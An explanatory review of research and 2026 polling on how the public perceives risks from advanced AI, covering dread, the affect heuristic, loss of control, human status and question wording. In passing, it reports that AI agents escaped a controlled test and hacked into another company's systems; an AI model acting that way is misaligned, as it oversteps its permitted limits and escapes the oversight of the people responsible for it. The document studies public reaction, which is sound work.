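# What drives public risk perception of advanced AI

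## What risk perception means and how researchers measure it

Public risk perception of advanced AI is how likely and how severe people outside the field think harm from artificial intelligence would be, and how much it worries them. "Advanced AI" includes both the chatbots and software agents now in use and the far more capable systems that developers hope to build. Psychologists, political scientists and pollsters study these perceptions, largely with ideas that earlier researchers developed to study perceptions of nuclear power, pesticides and food additives.

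Perceived risk can differ greatly from actual risk. Cars kill and injure many more people than nuclear power does, yet nuclear power often feels less safe. Widespread fear of AI, or indifference to it, therefore doesn't show how dangerous AI is. People may fear that humans will lose control of the machines, or capable machines may unsettle their sense of human standing and uniqueness, even when they don't expect anyone to get hurt.

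### Likelihood, severity, worry and support for action

Technical analysts usually define risk as the probability of an event times the size of the harm. Kasperson, Renn and colleagues (1988), in *The Social Amplification of Risk*, pointed out that by this definition society should be indifferent between a one-in-a-million chance of a million deaths and one certain death, since both have the same expected value. Most people aren't indifferent, because they also care whether they chose the risk, whether they can do anything about it, how familiar it is, and whether it could kill many people at once.

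It helps to distinguish four parts of how people view AI risk: how likely they think harm is, how severe they think it would be, how worried they feel, and whether they support action such as regulation or a ban. A woman might put the chance of an AI catastrophe at one in a hundred, think it would be the worst event in history, feel little worry, and want strict laws. Her brother might think catastrophe is likely, feel sick about it, and oppose the laws because he expects the government to botch them. If a pollster asked "How concerned are you about AI?", both may well give the same answer. A question about human extinction fixes severity at its maximum, so only the other three can vary.

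In *What Does the Public Think About AI?*, a review for the Centre for the Governance of AI, Dreksler, Law and colleagues (2025) similarly distinguish what people think about any subject from how they feel about it, and note that neither translates directly into what they do. The review draws on a database of about 1,800 survey questions from 218 studies. The vast majority of those on public opinion measure what people think, so there is much less evidence about how they feel about AI. This gap matters because feelings play a large part in psychological accounts of risk perception. In *Affect, Risk, and Decision Making*, Slovic, Peters and colleagues (2005) distinguish "risk as feelings", a fast and instinctive reaction to danger, from "risk as analysis", which is based on logic and deliberation. A person can judge the risk from a hazard to be low and still fear it strongly.

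Support for action on AI is an especially poor measure of alarm about it. Dreksler and colleagues found that the public generally supports regulating AI and has low to middling trust in technology companies to govern themselves. Someone might therefore support a new law mainly because they distrust the companies, even if they have no vivid fear of the technology.

Salience is how readily an issue comes to mind unprompted and how highly it ranks among a person's other concerns. People can call AI very dangerous when an interviewer brings it up and then not think about it again for a month.

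### Dread and the unknown

The standard method for explaining why some hazards frighten people more than others dates from the 1970s. Psychologists call it the psychometric approach, and it measures perceived risk with rating scales. In *How safe is safe enough?*, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) asked participants to rate thirty activities and technologies on nine qualities, including whether people face the risk voluntarily, whether it kills immediately or after a delay, whether those exposed understand it, and whether they can control it.

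The nine scales were partly redundant. Hazards that people rated as catastrophic also tended to get high ratings for dread and fatal consequences, and hazards that seemed new also tended to seem poorly understood. Factor analysis, a statistical technique that looks for a few underlying dimensions behind many correlated ratings, reduced the scales to two dimensions. *Perception of risk* (Slovic, 1987) made one version of these famous. In it, "dread risk" covers how uncontrollable, catastrophic, fatal and involuntary a hazard seems, and "unknown risk" covers how new, unobservable and poorly understood it seems and how slowly its harm appears. Each hazard then has a place on a two-dimensional map. One of the most consistent findings in this tradition is that a hazard's dread score predicts its perceived risk better than anything else the scales measure.

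Nuclear technology sat at the frightening end. Experts, students, members of the League of Women Voters and members of a civic club gave quite similar descriptions of the thirty hazards, and nuclear power scored at or near the extreme on every undesirable quality. People saw its risks as involuntary, delayed, unknown, unfamiliar, uncontrollable, catastrophic and fatal. Nuclear weapons shared the top of the dread dimension with it, for reasons that need little explaining: a nuclear war could kill enormous numbers of people who never agreed to the risk and could do nothing to stop it. (Writers who compare AI to nuclear weapons are borrowing the most dreaded object on the map.)

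The map has two limits that matter for AI. It uses ratings averaged over people, so it can help explain why the public fears nuclear power more than bicycles, but not why one person worries and another doesn't. It also covers only the qualities its designers chose to ask about. A machine that nobody can switch off fits the description of dread almost exactly, but a machine that makes people feel less special has no obvious place on the map, because none of the nine scales concerns human dignity or standing. Dread's success as a predictor is therefore some reason to take the control explanation seriously, but no reason to dismiss the status explanation. Psychologists also dispute whether the dread dimension measures a feeling or mostly a sober estimate of how severe the consequences would be.

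### How feeling and society shape the judgement

Among real activities, riskier ones tend to be more beneficial, since society seldom tolerates things that are both dangerous and useless. Yet people often judge riskier things to be less beneficial. In *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits*, Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues (2000) explain this by the affect heuristic, a mental shortcut in which people judge both risk and benefit from an overall good or bad feeling about a thing. They gave 213 Oregon undergraduates short texts about either the risks or the benefits of nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives. After a paragraph on the good safety record of nuclear power, its average judged risk fell from 7.48 to 6.61 on a ten-point scale, and its judged benefit rose from 5.25 to 6.02, though the paragraph did not mention benefits. In another experiment, with 54 Australian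 students, a 5.2-second deadline for each rating strengthened the negative link between risk and benefit, as one would expect if hurried people rely more on feeling (the difference between the groups was only borderline by one of the measures). The effect is a fairly loose tendency. The texts shifted the judgement they targeted in the intended direction in only half of the attempts, and when they did, the other judgement changed as predicted 45% of the time. Still, if AI works like nuclear power here, a story about AI curing diseases could make AI seem safer even if the story doesn't mention safety.

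Other people also shape how someone perceives a technological hazard. Kasperson and colleagues proposed that news media, scientists, activists, public agencies and friends act as "amplification stations", which filter signals about a hazard, strengthen or weaken them, attach values to them and pass them on. They called this process the social amplification of risk. Their main example is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island reactor in Pennsylvania. They wrote that the radioactivity released was unlikely to kill anyone, but the accident devastated the utility that ran the plant, brought stricter regulation and raised public opposition to nuclear power. The process can also reduce concern. Smoking, indoor radon and driving without a seat belt drew little public interest relative to the deaths they caused. Kasperson and colleagues did not regard the amplified version as a distortion of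 some true risk, and they argued that the public reaction can correct for consequences that technical analysis leaves out. They rightly called their work a "fledgling conceptual framework" rather than a finished theory, since it allows for both amplification and attenuation and so can accommodate almost any outcome after the event. For AI, it is mainly useful as a reminder that alarm can rise or fall with the coverage while the technology stays the same.

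### Loss of control and human status

Loss of control means that people can no longer direct, correct or switch off AI systems. It differs from misuse, in which a person uses AI to do harm and the AI does what that person wants. It also differs from existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Loss of control could lead to such a disaster, but it could also cause only modest damage, and a deliberate attack could be catastrophic even if people controlled the AI throughout.

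The everyday word "control" is less precise than this. In *Are the robots taking over?*, Hilliard, Kazim and Ledain (2024) treat the fear that AI will grow away from human needs as fundamentally about control, and in the doomsday version humanity loses its agency. They also connect the fear of a takeover to biased hiring and criminal-justice software, where people cannot influence decisions about their own lives. Their paper is an opinionated argument that blames much of the fear on sensational media and poor knowledge of AI. A job applicant rejected by an algorithm has lost control of something, but the employer can still switch the algorithm off. Survey items about AI "taking control" may measure worry about this kind of loss or about humanity losing control of AI.

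Human status threat is the sense that AI lowers the standing, uniqueness or worth of humans, even if it harms nobody physically. It has three strands, which can come apart:

- Superiority over machines: the belief that humans are better than machines at the things that matter. When IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, it dented this belief for chess without resembling a person in any other way.
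- Uniqueness: the belief that humans are a category apart. A robot with a human face and human manners can trouble this belief even if it is clumsy and slow. Researchers quoted by IEEE Spectrum call the idea the "threat to distinctiveness" hypothesis: robots that look too much like people blur the line around the human category.
- Personal or occupational worth: the belief that one's own skills and work have value. A translator may not care in the least whether humanity is special and still feel diminished when free software does her job well.

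Intergroup threat theory, which psychologists developed to explain hostility between groups of people, distinguishes realistic threats from symbolic ones. Realistic threats are to a group's power, resources or well-being, as when people fear that newcomers will take their jobs or attack them. Symbolic threats are to the group's values, identity or way of life. Yogeeswaran, Złotowski and Livingstone (2016), in *The Interactive Effects of Robot Anthropomorphism and Robot Ability on Perceived Threat*, applied this distinction to robots, treating humanity as the group and robots as the outsiders. They use "identity threat" to mean a perceived threat to what makes the group distinct or valued.

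Research on the borrowed theory, even among humans, includes many studies that link perceived threats to attitudes about other groups but fewer experiments that deliberately create the threats. The two explanations of AI alarm also fit the theory's categories imperfectly. Loss of control looks like a realistic threat because it endangers safety and power, but it would also lower humanity's status. Some people who say they fear losing control may mind that loss of status as much as the danger.

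Job loss is the hardest case to classify because it threatens both income, which is a realistic threat, and a person's sense of worth, which is an identity threat. Yogeeswaran and colleagues count jobs as realistic, along with safety and resources, which fits the loss of income but not the loss of worth. If a hospital bought a better diagnostic system and guaranteed its radiologist her salary for life, any distress she still felt would be about worth rather than income. Survey questions rarely include such a guarantee, so a respondent who says that AI threatens jobs could be expressing either concern. This ambiguity affects much of the evidence, since Dreksler and colleagues list job automation among the most prominent risks that the public sees in AI.

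### What each kind of study can show

Opinion polls with well-drawn samples can estimate what share of a country's adults say they are worried about AI, and pollsters can track changes in that share by repeating the same question. Question wording, question order and the choice of sample can all affect the result. A poll can't by itself establish why people hold a view, even when pollsters ask them, because people are not always good judges of their own reasons.

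Correlational surveys relate one answer to another, or to traits such as age and education. Suppose that people who believe strongly in human uniqueness also fear AI more. The belief might cause the fear, the fear might lead people to insist on human uniqueness, or a general dislike of technology might produce both. Statistical controls can weaken some of these alternative explanations, but only by accounting for factors the researchers measured.

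Experiments deal with that problem by assigning people to groups at random, which makes the groups similar on average before they read anything. In a vignette experiment, the groups read descriptions that differ in one feature; in a framing experiment, they read different messages about the same issue. *Robocalypse?*, a study of 163 German university students, used short texts to present a robot called VIVA as either high or low in autonomy. Students who read the high-autonomy version reported about as many conflicting thoughts and feelings as the others but described themselves as more torn. In a further analysis, the difference in how torn they felt was no longer statistically significant, which means that chance alone could plausibly have produced it.

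Even where a difference holds up, it can be hard to say what the texts changed in readers' minds. A robot that acts on its own is harder to control and also more like a person, so raising its autonomy in an experiment may increase two kinds of perceived threat at once. *Can we control it?* (Złotowski, Yogeeswaran and Bartneck, 2017) examined both realistic threats, to safety and resources, and identity threats, to human identity and uniqueness. Researchers can tell the two apart only by measuring them separately or varying them independently. Many of these experiments also concern robots with bodies. Laypeople often equate robots with AI, but a reaction to a humanlike face need not carry over to a program in a data centre.

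Discourse analysis is the study of what people say and write in newspapers, speeches and social media. Researchers can use it to trace which fears circulate, who voices them and which comparisons become common. However, the people who post and publish are not a representative sample of the public, and a common comparison may not have persuaded anyone.

Experimenters often report their results as an effect size, d, which is the difference between two group averages divided by the spread (the standard deviation) of individual answers. Say that one group reads a neutral text about AI and rates its worry at 4.0 on average on a seven-point scale, while another reads about an AI that resists shutdown and averages 4.5. If individual answers have a spread of 1.5, then

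d = (4.5 − 4.0) / 1.5 ≈ 0.33.

By convention, a d of about 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium, so this falls in between. The two groups would overlap heavily. If the answers follow a bell curve, a randomly picked reader of the shutdown text would be more worried than a randomly picked reader of the neutral text about 59% of the time, compared with 50% if the texts made no difference. The deadline that Finucane and colleagues set for their hurried students had a much larger effect, cutting the time they spent on the risk ratings by a d of about 1.1. Effects on attitudes are usually far smaller. In a large enough sample, even a d of 0.05 can be statistically significant, which only means that chance alone is unlikely to have produced the difference.

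## What opinion polls show about public alarm

When pollsters ask Americans whether AI could threaten human survival, most say they are concerned. But the share who sound alarmed depends heavily on the wording, ranging from about a quarter to nearly three-quarters in polls from 2026 alone. Few people rank AI among their top political issues. Answers to questions that pollsters have repeated over the years suggest that much of the growth in pessimism came before the summer and autumn of 2026, when AI agents broke out of a test and company leaders called for a slowdown.

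### The polls of autumn 2026

The latest polls followed a run of bad news about AI. According to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*, OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, revealed over the summer that its AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, had escaped a controlled test and hacked into another company's systems. In September a researcher at Anthropic, a rival developer, publicly quit over fears that AI could wipe out humanity. Then, on 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling on the top US AI companies to slow down together. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, and Elon Musk backed him.

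The next day, the polling firm Public First began an online survey of 2,064 US adults for Politico, which ran over 13–15 September. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reported that 17% called it "almost certain" that advanced AI could destroy humanity, 20% called the risk significant and 26% called it moderate, a total of 63%. Landymore's *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (2026) reported that another 22% saw a very small risk or none. "Terrified" overstates the result, since the largest group in that majority called the risk moderate.

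Reuters and the polling firm Ipsos surveyed 1,277 adults online in a poll that ended on 20 September and had a margin of error of 3 points. Slowing down AI development would be a good thing, said 55% of respondents, while 13% said it would be a bad thing. CBS News polled 2,051 adults on 16–18 September for *Will AI harm humans?* (2026). Most worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, but they wanted to slow development rather than stop it.

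Quinnipiac University published the highest figure on 30 September in *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), with 73% of adults concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival" (38% very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned). Another 11% were not concerned at all. In October the Associated Press and its polling partner NORC reported that 64% of adults thought AI was developing "too fast", while 27% said the pace was "about right" and 8% "too slow" (Los Angeles Times, *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*).

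### How wording changes the answer

None of these questions measures whether people expect AI to cause human extinction. The magazine The Argument came closer when it polled 3,008 registered voters between 29 May and 3 June 2026. In that poll, 27% thought it likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI (Jain, 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*).

The British polling firm YouGov has used another version of the question since April 2023, when it asked 20,810 US adults "how concerned, if at all," they were about the possibility that AI "will cause the end of the human race on Earth" (YouGov, 2023). 19% were very concerned and 27% somewhat concerned. When YouGov (2025) asked 1,112 adult citizens in June 2025, 43% were very or somewhat concerned.

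| What the pollster asked about | Poll | Answers counted as alarm | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concern that future AI "could potentially threaten human survival" | Quinnipiac University, September 2026 | Very or somewhat concerned | 73% |
| Risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity | Politico, in The Express Tribune, September 2026 | Moderate, significant or almost certain | 63% |
| The same question | The same poll | Significant or almost certain | 37% |
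| Concern that AI "will cause the end of the human race" | YouGov, June 2025 | Very or somewhat concerned | 43% |
| Likelihood of human extinction because of AI | The Argument, in Jain, May–June 2026 | Likely | 27% |

Suppose a woman thinks there is a 5% chance that AI will wipe out humanity. She tells Quinnipiac that she is somewhat concerned, and might tell Public First that the risk is moderate, because a one in twenty chance of everybody dying is frightening. But she tells The Argument that extinction is unlikely, because she thinks humanity has a 95% chance of surviving. Two of the three polls count her as alarmed, even though her belief is the same in all three.

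The three key words have different meanings. "Likely" refers only to probability, and most people take it to mean something like better than even. "Concerned" also covers how bad the outcome would be and how the person feels about it. Extinction is so bad that even a small probability of it can justify concern. "Risk" is ambiguous, since one person may read it as probability while another also considers the size of the disaster, as a safety engineer would.

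Answers also depend on the event the question describes. AI could "potentially threaten" human survival without ending it, so someone who is confident that people would stop it in time can still say yes to Quinnipiac. YouGov's question is about AI actually ending the human race. Two YouGov polls from 2023 suggest how much such differences can affect results. In April, 46% of adults were concerned about AI ending the human race. WIOD's *Poll* (2023) reported that in August, among registered voters, 75% of Democrats and 78% of Republicans believed that AI could someday pose a threat to the existence of the human race. Opinion is unlikely to have moved by some 30 points in four months, given that no two consecutive readings of the April question between 2023 and mid-2025 differ by more than 7 points.

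The answer options also affect the results. Politico gave respondents a choice between two positions, and 48% said that AI was "good enough" and companies should pause development, while 31% said that development should continue because of its benefits. Quinnipiac offered four positions on pace, and only 30% chose to stop developing powerful AI until its safety could be evaluated, while 47% chose to slow down. Presumably, many people who prefer a pause to full speed would choose something in between if a poll offered it.

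Ranking questions lower percentages further. In August 2025 YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) asked 1,128 adult citizens to choose up to three of the most likely causes of human extinction from a list. Even nuclear war got only 55%. Respondents who worry a lot about AI can still leave it out because three other dangers seem worse, and those who choose it may think extinction from any cause is very unlikely.

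People also call a wide range of statements about AI likely when asked about each one separately. In a Yahoo/YouGov poll of 1,770 adults in October 2025, most respondents thought it likely that AI would one day destroy humanity. Yet 61% also thought it likely that AI would keep improving but "never surpass human intelligence", according to Android Central (2025). At least a tenth of the sample must therefore have called both statements likely. They may have had a coherent scenario in mind, such as an AI less intelligent than humans controlling weapons, or they may have agreed with two statements that each sounded plausible.

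For these reasons, 73% is not the share of Americans who expect doom. The figure is still informative, because respondents could have said they were not concerned, and a quarter of them did.

### Human misuse, machines acting alone and human uniqueness

Quinnipiac also asked which concerned people more, humans using AI to harm humanity or autonomous AI agents doing the harm. Human misuse was the greater concern for 52% and autonomous agents for 33%, while 12% offered no opinion and 2% volunteered that neither would happen. CBS News asked about the two risks separately and found the same order. Most people worried about models acting on their own, and a larger share worried about people misusing them.

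This counts somewhat against the idea that fear of losing control drives public alarm. Both polls came within weeks of the slowdown calls and the resignation, and only a couple of months after news of agents that had escaped a test, when machines acting alone should have been unusually easy to imagine. Respondents still worried more about other people than about machines acting alone. Quinnipiac also found that 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, which fits this result. The result may also reflect experience, since scams and faked videos are familiar to many people and rogue agents to hardly anyone. When YouGov used an AI interviewer to hold open-ended interviews with UK residents in 2026, 32% brought up misuse and online harms in their own words.

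However, a forced choice measures only which fear is larger. Someone who is very frightened of autonomous AI but slightly more frightened of terrorists with AI counts only towards the 52%. The CBS result suggests that many people hold both fears. A third of adults is also a large share to put autonomous agents first, given that most people knew of this danger only from films until recently. There is no way to tell whether that share has grown without an earlier poll that asked the same question.

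Large majorities favor human control of AI when polls ask about it. In the AP-NORC poll, about 8 in 10 adults said it was extremely or very important for the US government to ensure that AI stays under human control. Respondents could agree without giving anything up, and few people would call human control unimportant. Still, they didn't rate every goal that highly. Only about half gave the same importance to promoting innovation, and slightly fewer to competing with China. About as many people wanted the government to protect workers as wanted it to ensure human control.

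On 3–6 November 2026, the Russian polling group Russian Field asked 1,800 adults online whether fears that AI could escape human control were justified or exaggerated. Komsomolskaya Pravda's *Большинство россиян назвали реальной угрозу потери контроля над ИИ* ("Most Russians called the threat of losing control over AI real", 2026) reports that 18% thought the fears definitely justified, 41% rather justified and 31% exaggerated. (The article gives the total who thought them justified as over 60%, but its own figures add up to 59%.) A person can call a fear justified without feeling it, so the poll is closer to a measure of how plausible people find the threat than of how worried they are.

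Pollsters seldom ask about human status, but University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Public Attitudes on AI* (2026) found that 64.4% of Americans at least somewhat agreed that using AI in science and technology would "make it too difficult to say what is human and what is not". This statement closely matches the uniqueness strand of status threat. Nearly the same share, 65.9%, agreed that AI would "allow humanity to push beyond its current limits", so many people must have agreed with both statements. The 64.4% figure suggests that unease about human uniqueness is common, but it doesn't establish that this unease makes anyone fear AI. Quinnipiac's respondents could choose only between misuse and autonomous agents, so they couldn't say that it bothered them more than either.

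### What has changed since 2021

Our World in Data, a research site, notes that long-run, comparable opinion data on AI are rare because most surveys capture only a single moment. A few pollsters have repeated a question, and *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (Pew Research Center, 2026) reports the longest of these series. Every year since 2021, Pew has asked whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes people feel more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. The latest sample was 3,488 adults, with a margin of error of 1.8 points (Pew Research Center, 2026).

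Since April 2025, Quinnipiac has asked whether AI will do more harm than good in people's day-to-day lives. Bloomberg Government's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) reported the March 2026 result. Quinnipiac University (2026) also tracks whether people expect AI to reduce the number of jobs. Gallup asks workers whether they worry that technology will make their own job obsolete, and Saad's *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (2026) includes this series. YouGov (2023) provides a second 2023 result for its extinction question, and MarketingProfs reported the late 2024 result.

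| Repeated question | Source | Readings |
|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited about AI in daily life | Pew Research Center | 37% (2021), 38% (2022), 52% (2023), 51% (2024), 50% (2025), 52% (June 2026) |
| Very or somewhat concerned that AI will end the human race | YouGov, YouGov, MarketingProfs, YouGov | 46% (April 2023), 43% (November 2023), 36% (late 2024), 37% (March 2025), 43% (June 2025) |
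| AI's effects on society will be negative | YouGov | 34% (December 2024), 40% (March 2025), 41% (April 2025), 47% (June 2025) |
| AI will do more harm than good in daily life | Bloomberg Government, Quinnipiac University | 44% (April 2025), 55% (March 2026), 53% (September 2026) |
| AI will reduce the number of jobs | Quinnipiac University | 56% (April 2025), 70% (March 2026) |
| Workers worried that technology will make their job obsolete | Saad | 20% (2025), 27% (2026) |

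Pew's figure rose most between 2022 and 2023, as ChatGPT spread, and has barely moved since. Between 2023 and mid-2025, concern about extinction fell by ten points and then recovered most of the loss. YouGov recorded 41% in March 2026, but that question was about "a technology" ending the human race, so the result isn't directly comparable with the earlier results.

Expectations about ordinary life worsened much more. The share who expected AI to harm society rose by 13 points in about six months, and the share who expected more harm than good in daily life rose by 11 points in less than a year. The recent growth in pessimism seems to be more about jobs and everyday life than survival. But the evidence on jobs is mixed. In YouGov's polls, the share of workers who thought AI would reduce jobs in their own industry fell from 48% in August 2024 to 31% in June 2025, and the share worried about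 their own job or hours stayed at about 35% for two years.

Other poll series differ even in the direction of change. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports that 63% of registered voters in a December 2025 Fox News poll were extremely or very worried about AI, up 7 points in two years. Gallup (2026) reports that Americans' attitudes towards AI improved for two years, then worsened in 2026. The answer options probably explain part of the difference. Pew lets people say that they are equally concerned and excited, and more than a third do, so someone can become much more worried without changing their answer. Quinnipiac asks people to weigh harm against good, so a slight change of mind can change their answer.

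### Whether the events of 2026 raised alarm

Few of the questions that pollsters asked both before and after the break-ins and the slowdown calls show a rise in public alarm. In Quinnipiac's polls, the share of people expecting AI to do more harm than good was 55% in March and 53% in September, which its pollsters called little changed.

Reuters/Ipsos recorded a small rise. The share who thought AI was having a negative impact on society went from 36% in August to 39% in September, the highest since the pollsters first asked in March. Each poll has its own sampling error, however. If the August sample was about as large as September's, with a margin of 3 points, the margin for the difference between them is

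3 × √2 ≈ 4.2 points,

so a rise of 3 points could easily be chance. August was also already after the July disclosures, which means that this comparison can test only for an effect of September's events.

Different pollsters asked similar questions throughout the year about the speed of AI development. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reported that 63% held that view in February. An Economist/YouGov poll found 71% in May, according to Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026), and the same pollster's next reading was 65% at the start of June (YouGov, 2026). AP-NORC's 64% in October is near the bottom of this range. The 6-point drop within a few weeks of spring, before any of the break-ins came to light, is a good reason not to read much into small differences in autumn. The October figure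 may also be slightly low compared with Pew's, because 16% of Pew's respondents said they weren't sure, while AP-NORC's three answers account for nearly everyone. If Pew's undecided respondents had chosen a side, some would surely have said "too quickly".

Most Americans already said they wanted slower AI development when Amodei called for a slowdown. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, surveyed 2,000 adults between 29 September and 5 October 2025. Nearly three-quarters supported slow, heavily regulated development, and just under two-thirds supported an immediate pause until AI was proven safe. The sponsor's campaigning is a reason for some caution, but commercial pollsters got similar results. The Daily Beast's *Americans Want Companies to Pump the Brakes on AI* (2025) reported that 77% in an Axios Harris poll wanted companies to get AI right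 even if progress was slower, and in the Fox News poll 8 in 10 voters favoured a careful approach.

News coverage can give a different impression. In October 2026, several outlets reported that AI had entered the top ten fears in Chapman University's annual survey for the first time. But the survey had never asked about AI before, according to Popular Science's *For the first time, artificial intelligence is a top 10 fear*, so AI couldn't have made the list in earlier years, however frightened people were. Marketplace's *AI is high on the list of what Americans fear most* (2026) also noted that Chapman had gathered the data in the spring.

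The best baseline from before the break-ins is *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center. It surveyed the same 1,241 people in February–March and June–July 2026, so a change in who answered can't explain a change in the results. The share of the full sample who expected AI to have a negative impact on the country over ten years went from 41.9% to 39.5%, a difference well within chance. Over the same months, opposition to new data centres in the respondents' own area rose from 48.9% to 60.6%. The survey could therefore detect fast changes in views about some parts of AI, but people's general outlook stayed the same.

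Even if alarm clearly rose between spring and autumn, polls alone would not show why. The break-ins, the researcher's resignation, the executives' appeals, the disputes over data centres and a midterm election campaign all fell within a few months, and every American could hear about all of them, so there is no comparable group that missed the news. More frequent polling would help only a little, because the events were connected. When an executive calls for a slowdown after a break-in, the appeal and the coverage of it remind people of the break-in. Some of the effects could also cancel out. A break-in may frighten people, while an executive's appeal may reassure them that someone is taking the danger seriously. The appeal may also make them suspicious. In the Politico poll, 26% thought that the leaders' warnings were marketing.

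The 69% of Reuters/Ipsos respondents who said they had followed the news of the slowdown calls probably already differed from everyone else in education, interest in politics and how much they worried about AI, so comparing the two groups would not isolate the effect of the news. To separate the effect of the break-in story from that of the executives' appeal, researchers would need to assign people at random to see one or the other. The polls do show that any jump in alarm on the broad questions pollsters repeated was small or had faded by the end of September. More specific fears, such as fear of autonomous agents, could have increased unnoticed because pollsters have no earlier figures for comparison.

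### Concern and salience

People in these polls said AI worried them after an interviewer or web form had raised the subject. To measure salience, pollsters ask people to name the country's most important problem or pick their top issues, so that AI is one of many possible answers, alongside concerns such as prices and healthcare.

In The Argument's poll, 27% of voters thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% put AI among their two top issues. 25% of voters thought extinction likely but left AI off their list, which is more than nine in ten of those who expected extinction. That leaves only about 2% of voters who both expected extinction and ranked AI as a top issue, so most of the 6% must have chosen AI for some other reason.

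Taken at face value, this result is strange, because human extinction should matter more to voters than grocery prices. Jain argues that the danger stays theoretical for voters until they see AI affect their own lives. He and his colleagues note that voters opposed a ban on automation in most industries but not in software engineering and manufacturing, where AI exposure is already highest. Alternatively, some people may expect extinction in several centuries, or may think that no government could prevent it. Others may have said "likely" without giving it much thought. The poll results fit all of these explanations, but the explanations lead to different predictions. If voters are waiting for tangible harm, an accident could very quickly turn their latent worry into a political demand. That is less likely if they answered carelessly, because they are then less worried than their answers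 suggest.

Jain expects fast movement and compares AI to abortion, where polls before 2022 didn't show how strongly voters would turn on Republicans once the Supreme Court overturned Roe v. Wade, the ruling that protected abortion rights. His poll came before the July disclosures, so it can't show whether they had a similar effect. In September, 69% said they had followed the slowdown news, but people are much more likely to follow a story than to let it decide their vote.

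Data centres already have some of the political weight that extinction risk lacks, and by September they had become an issue in midterm races. Texas Scorecard (2026) reported that 65% of the 1,397 adults in Quinnipiac's March poll opposed an AI data centre in their community, with 72% citing electricity costs and 64% citing water use. A candidate who opposes a data centre may therefore win votes from people worried about their electricity bills, and learn little about how many of them fear AI itself.

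## Which AI fears people rate highest

In a September 2026 Quinnipiac poll that asked Americans to choose between two dangers, more feared people misusing AI than AI agents doing harm on their own. To compare more dangers, some researchers have the same people rate a long list of possible harms. Crime, surveillance and false information rank at or near the top. Loss of control ranks lower, though still above most other items, and human extinction ranks lower still. Few of the lists include anything about human standing, and the items closest to it mostly get lower ratings.

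### Criminals, lost control and the end of humanity

The German survey *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2024) has the longest list, with 71 short statements about what AI will do or be in ten years, from "promotes innovation" to "considers humans as a threat". Its 1,100 participants were adults recruited from an online panel to match the German population on traits such as age, gender and education. Each participant rated a random 15 statements, so about 230 people rated each one.

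Participants used six-point scales to rate how likely each development was, how risky it was for them personally, how useful it was, and whether it would be positive or negative overall. The researchers dropped a fifth scale, for risk to society, because the answers closely tracked those for personal risk. They converted the average ratings to a range from −100 to +100, with 0 as the midpoint. A risk score of +100 would mean that everyone chose the riskiest answer.

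| In ten years, AI... | Expected | Risk | Benefit | Overall value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| is misused by criminals | 68 | 68 | −27 | −66 |
| supervises our private life | 56 | 67 | −28 | −51 |
| can no longer be controlled by humans | 18 | 57 | −24 | −46 |
| has its own consciousness | −11 | 51 | −15 | −37 |
| is more intelligent than humans | 18 | 49 | 5 | −22 |
| destroys many jobs | 46 | 49 | −14 | −34 |
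| is ahead of humans in its abilities | 30 | 43 | 10 | −15 |
| destroys humanity | −20 | 42 | −29 | −43 |
| creates valuable works of art | 15 | −11 | −38 | −16 |
| Average of all 71 statements | 13 | 35 | −5 | −20 |

Participants rated criminal misuse worst of all 71 developments for both risk and overall value, and rated only self-driving cars as more likely. They rated surveillance of private life and AI that "determines warfare" (66) as almost as risky. With about 230 ratings per statement, a difference of less than about ten points between two statements could easily be due to chance. Loss of control ranked eighth for risk and extinction 28th. On balance, participants expected loss of control to happen.

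The low risk score for extinction makes no sense if taken literally, because an AI that destroyed humanity would kill the participants, while a criminal using AI probably wouldn't. Participants thought extinction unlikely, but that doesn't seem to explain the score. They also thought it unlikely that AI would administer justice (−29), yet rated that as very risky (65), and expectancy had no significant relationship with risk across the 71 statements. The question about overall value also told participants to assume that the development had come true, and extinction still averaged only −43.

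Some participants may have answered carelessly. The median time for the whole questionnaire, which included 75 ratings of AI statements, was 9.8 minutes, or less than eight seconds per rating. However, careless answers would also have pulled the score for criminal misuse towards zero. It seems more likely that people have a ready reaction to fraud but not to extinction. Brauner and colleagues describe the ratings as quick, heuristic judgements. The low rank of extinction is therefore better evidence that the idea stirs weak feelings than that people would consider it a minor harm.

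The eight highest-ranked risks all involve power over people. Besides crime, private surveillance, warfare, justice and loss of control, they include AI that makes political decisions (63), knows everything about the respondent (61) and decides on hiring and firing (58). Most concern control in the everyday sense rather than loss of control in the strict sense. When participants chose a main focus for AI governance, 45% picked human control and supervision, compared with 13% for transparency and 12% for data protection. This is consistent with a fear of losing control of AI, but supervision would also help against criminals and employers.

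### Machines that surpass people

None of the 71 statements is about AI making humans less special or valuable. The closest ones describe AI as superior to humans. Participants rated an AI more intelligent than humans as riskier than average but slightly useful, and they rated an AI that "learns faster than humans" as almost neutral overall (−4). If people found being outclassed very painful in itself, these scores should be worse.

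Consciousness is more relevant to human uniqueness, because many people think machines can't have an inner life. People rated it worse than superior intelligence. But a conscious machine might also have its own aims and refuse orders, so the high risk score could reflect fear that humans would lose control.

AI art received the second-lowest scores for both risk and benefit. Participants may have disliked it because they felt it threatened human status, even though they saw little physical danger in it, or they may have just found machine-made paintings pointless. The survey cannot distinguish between these explanations.

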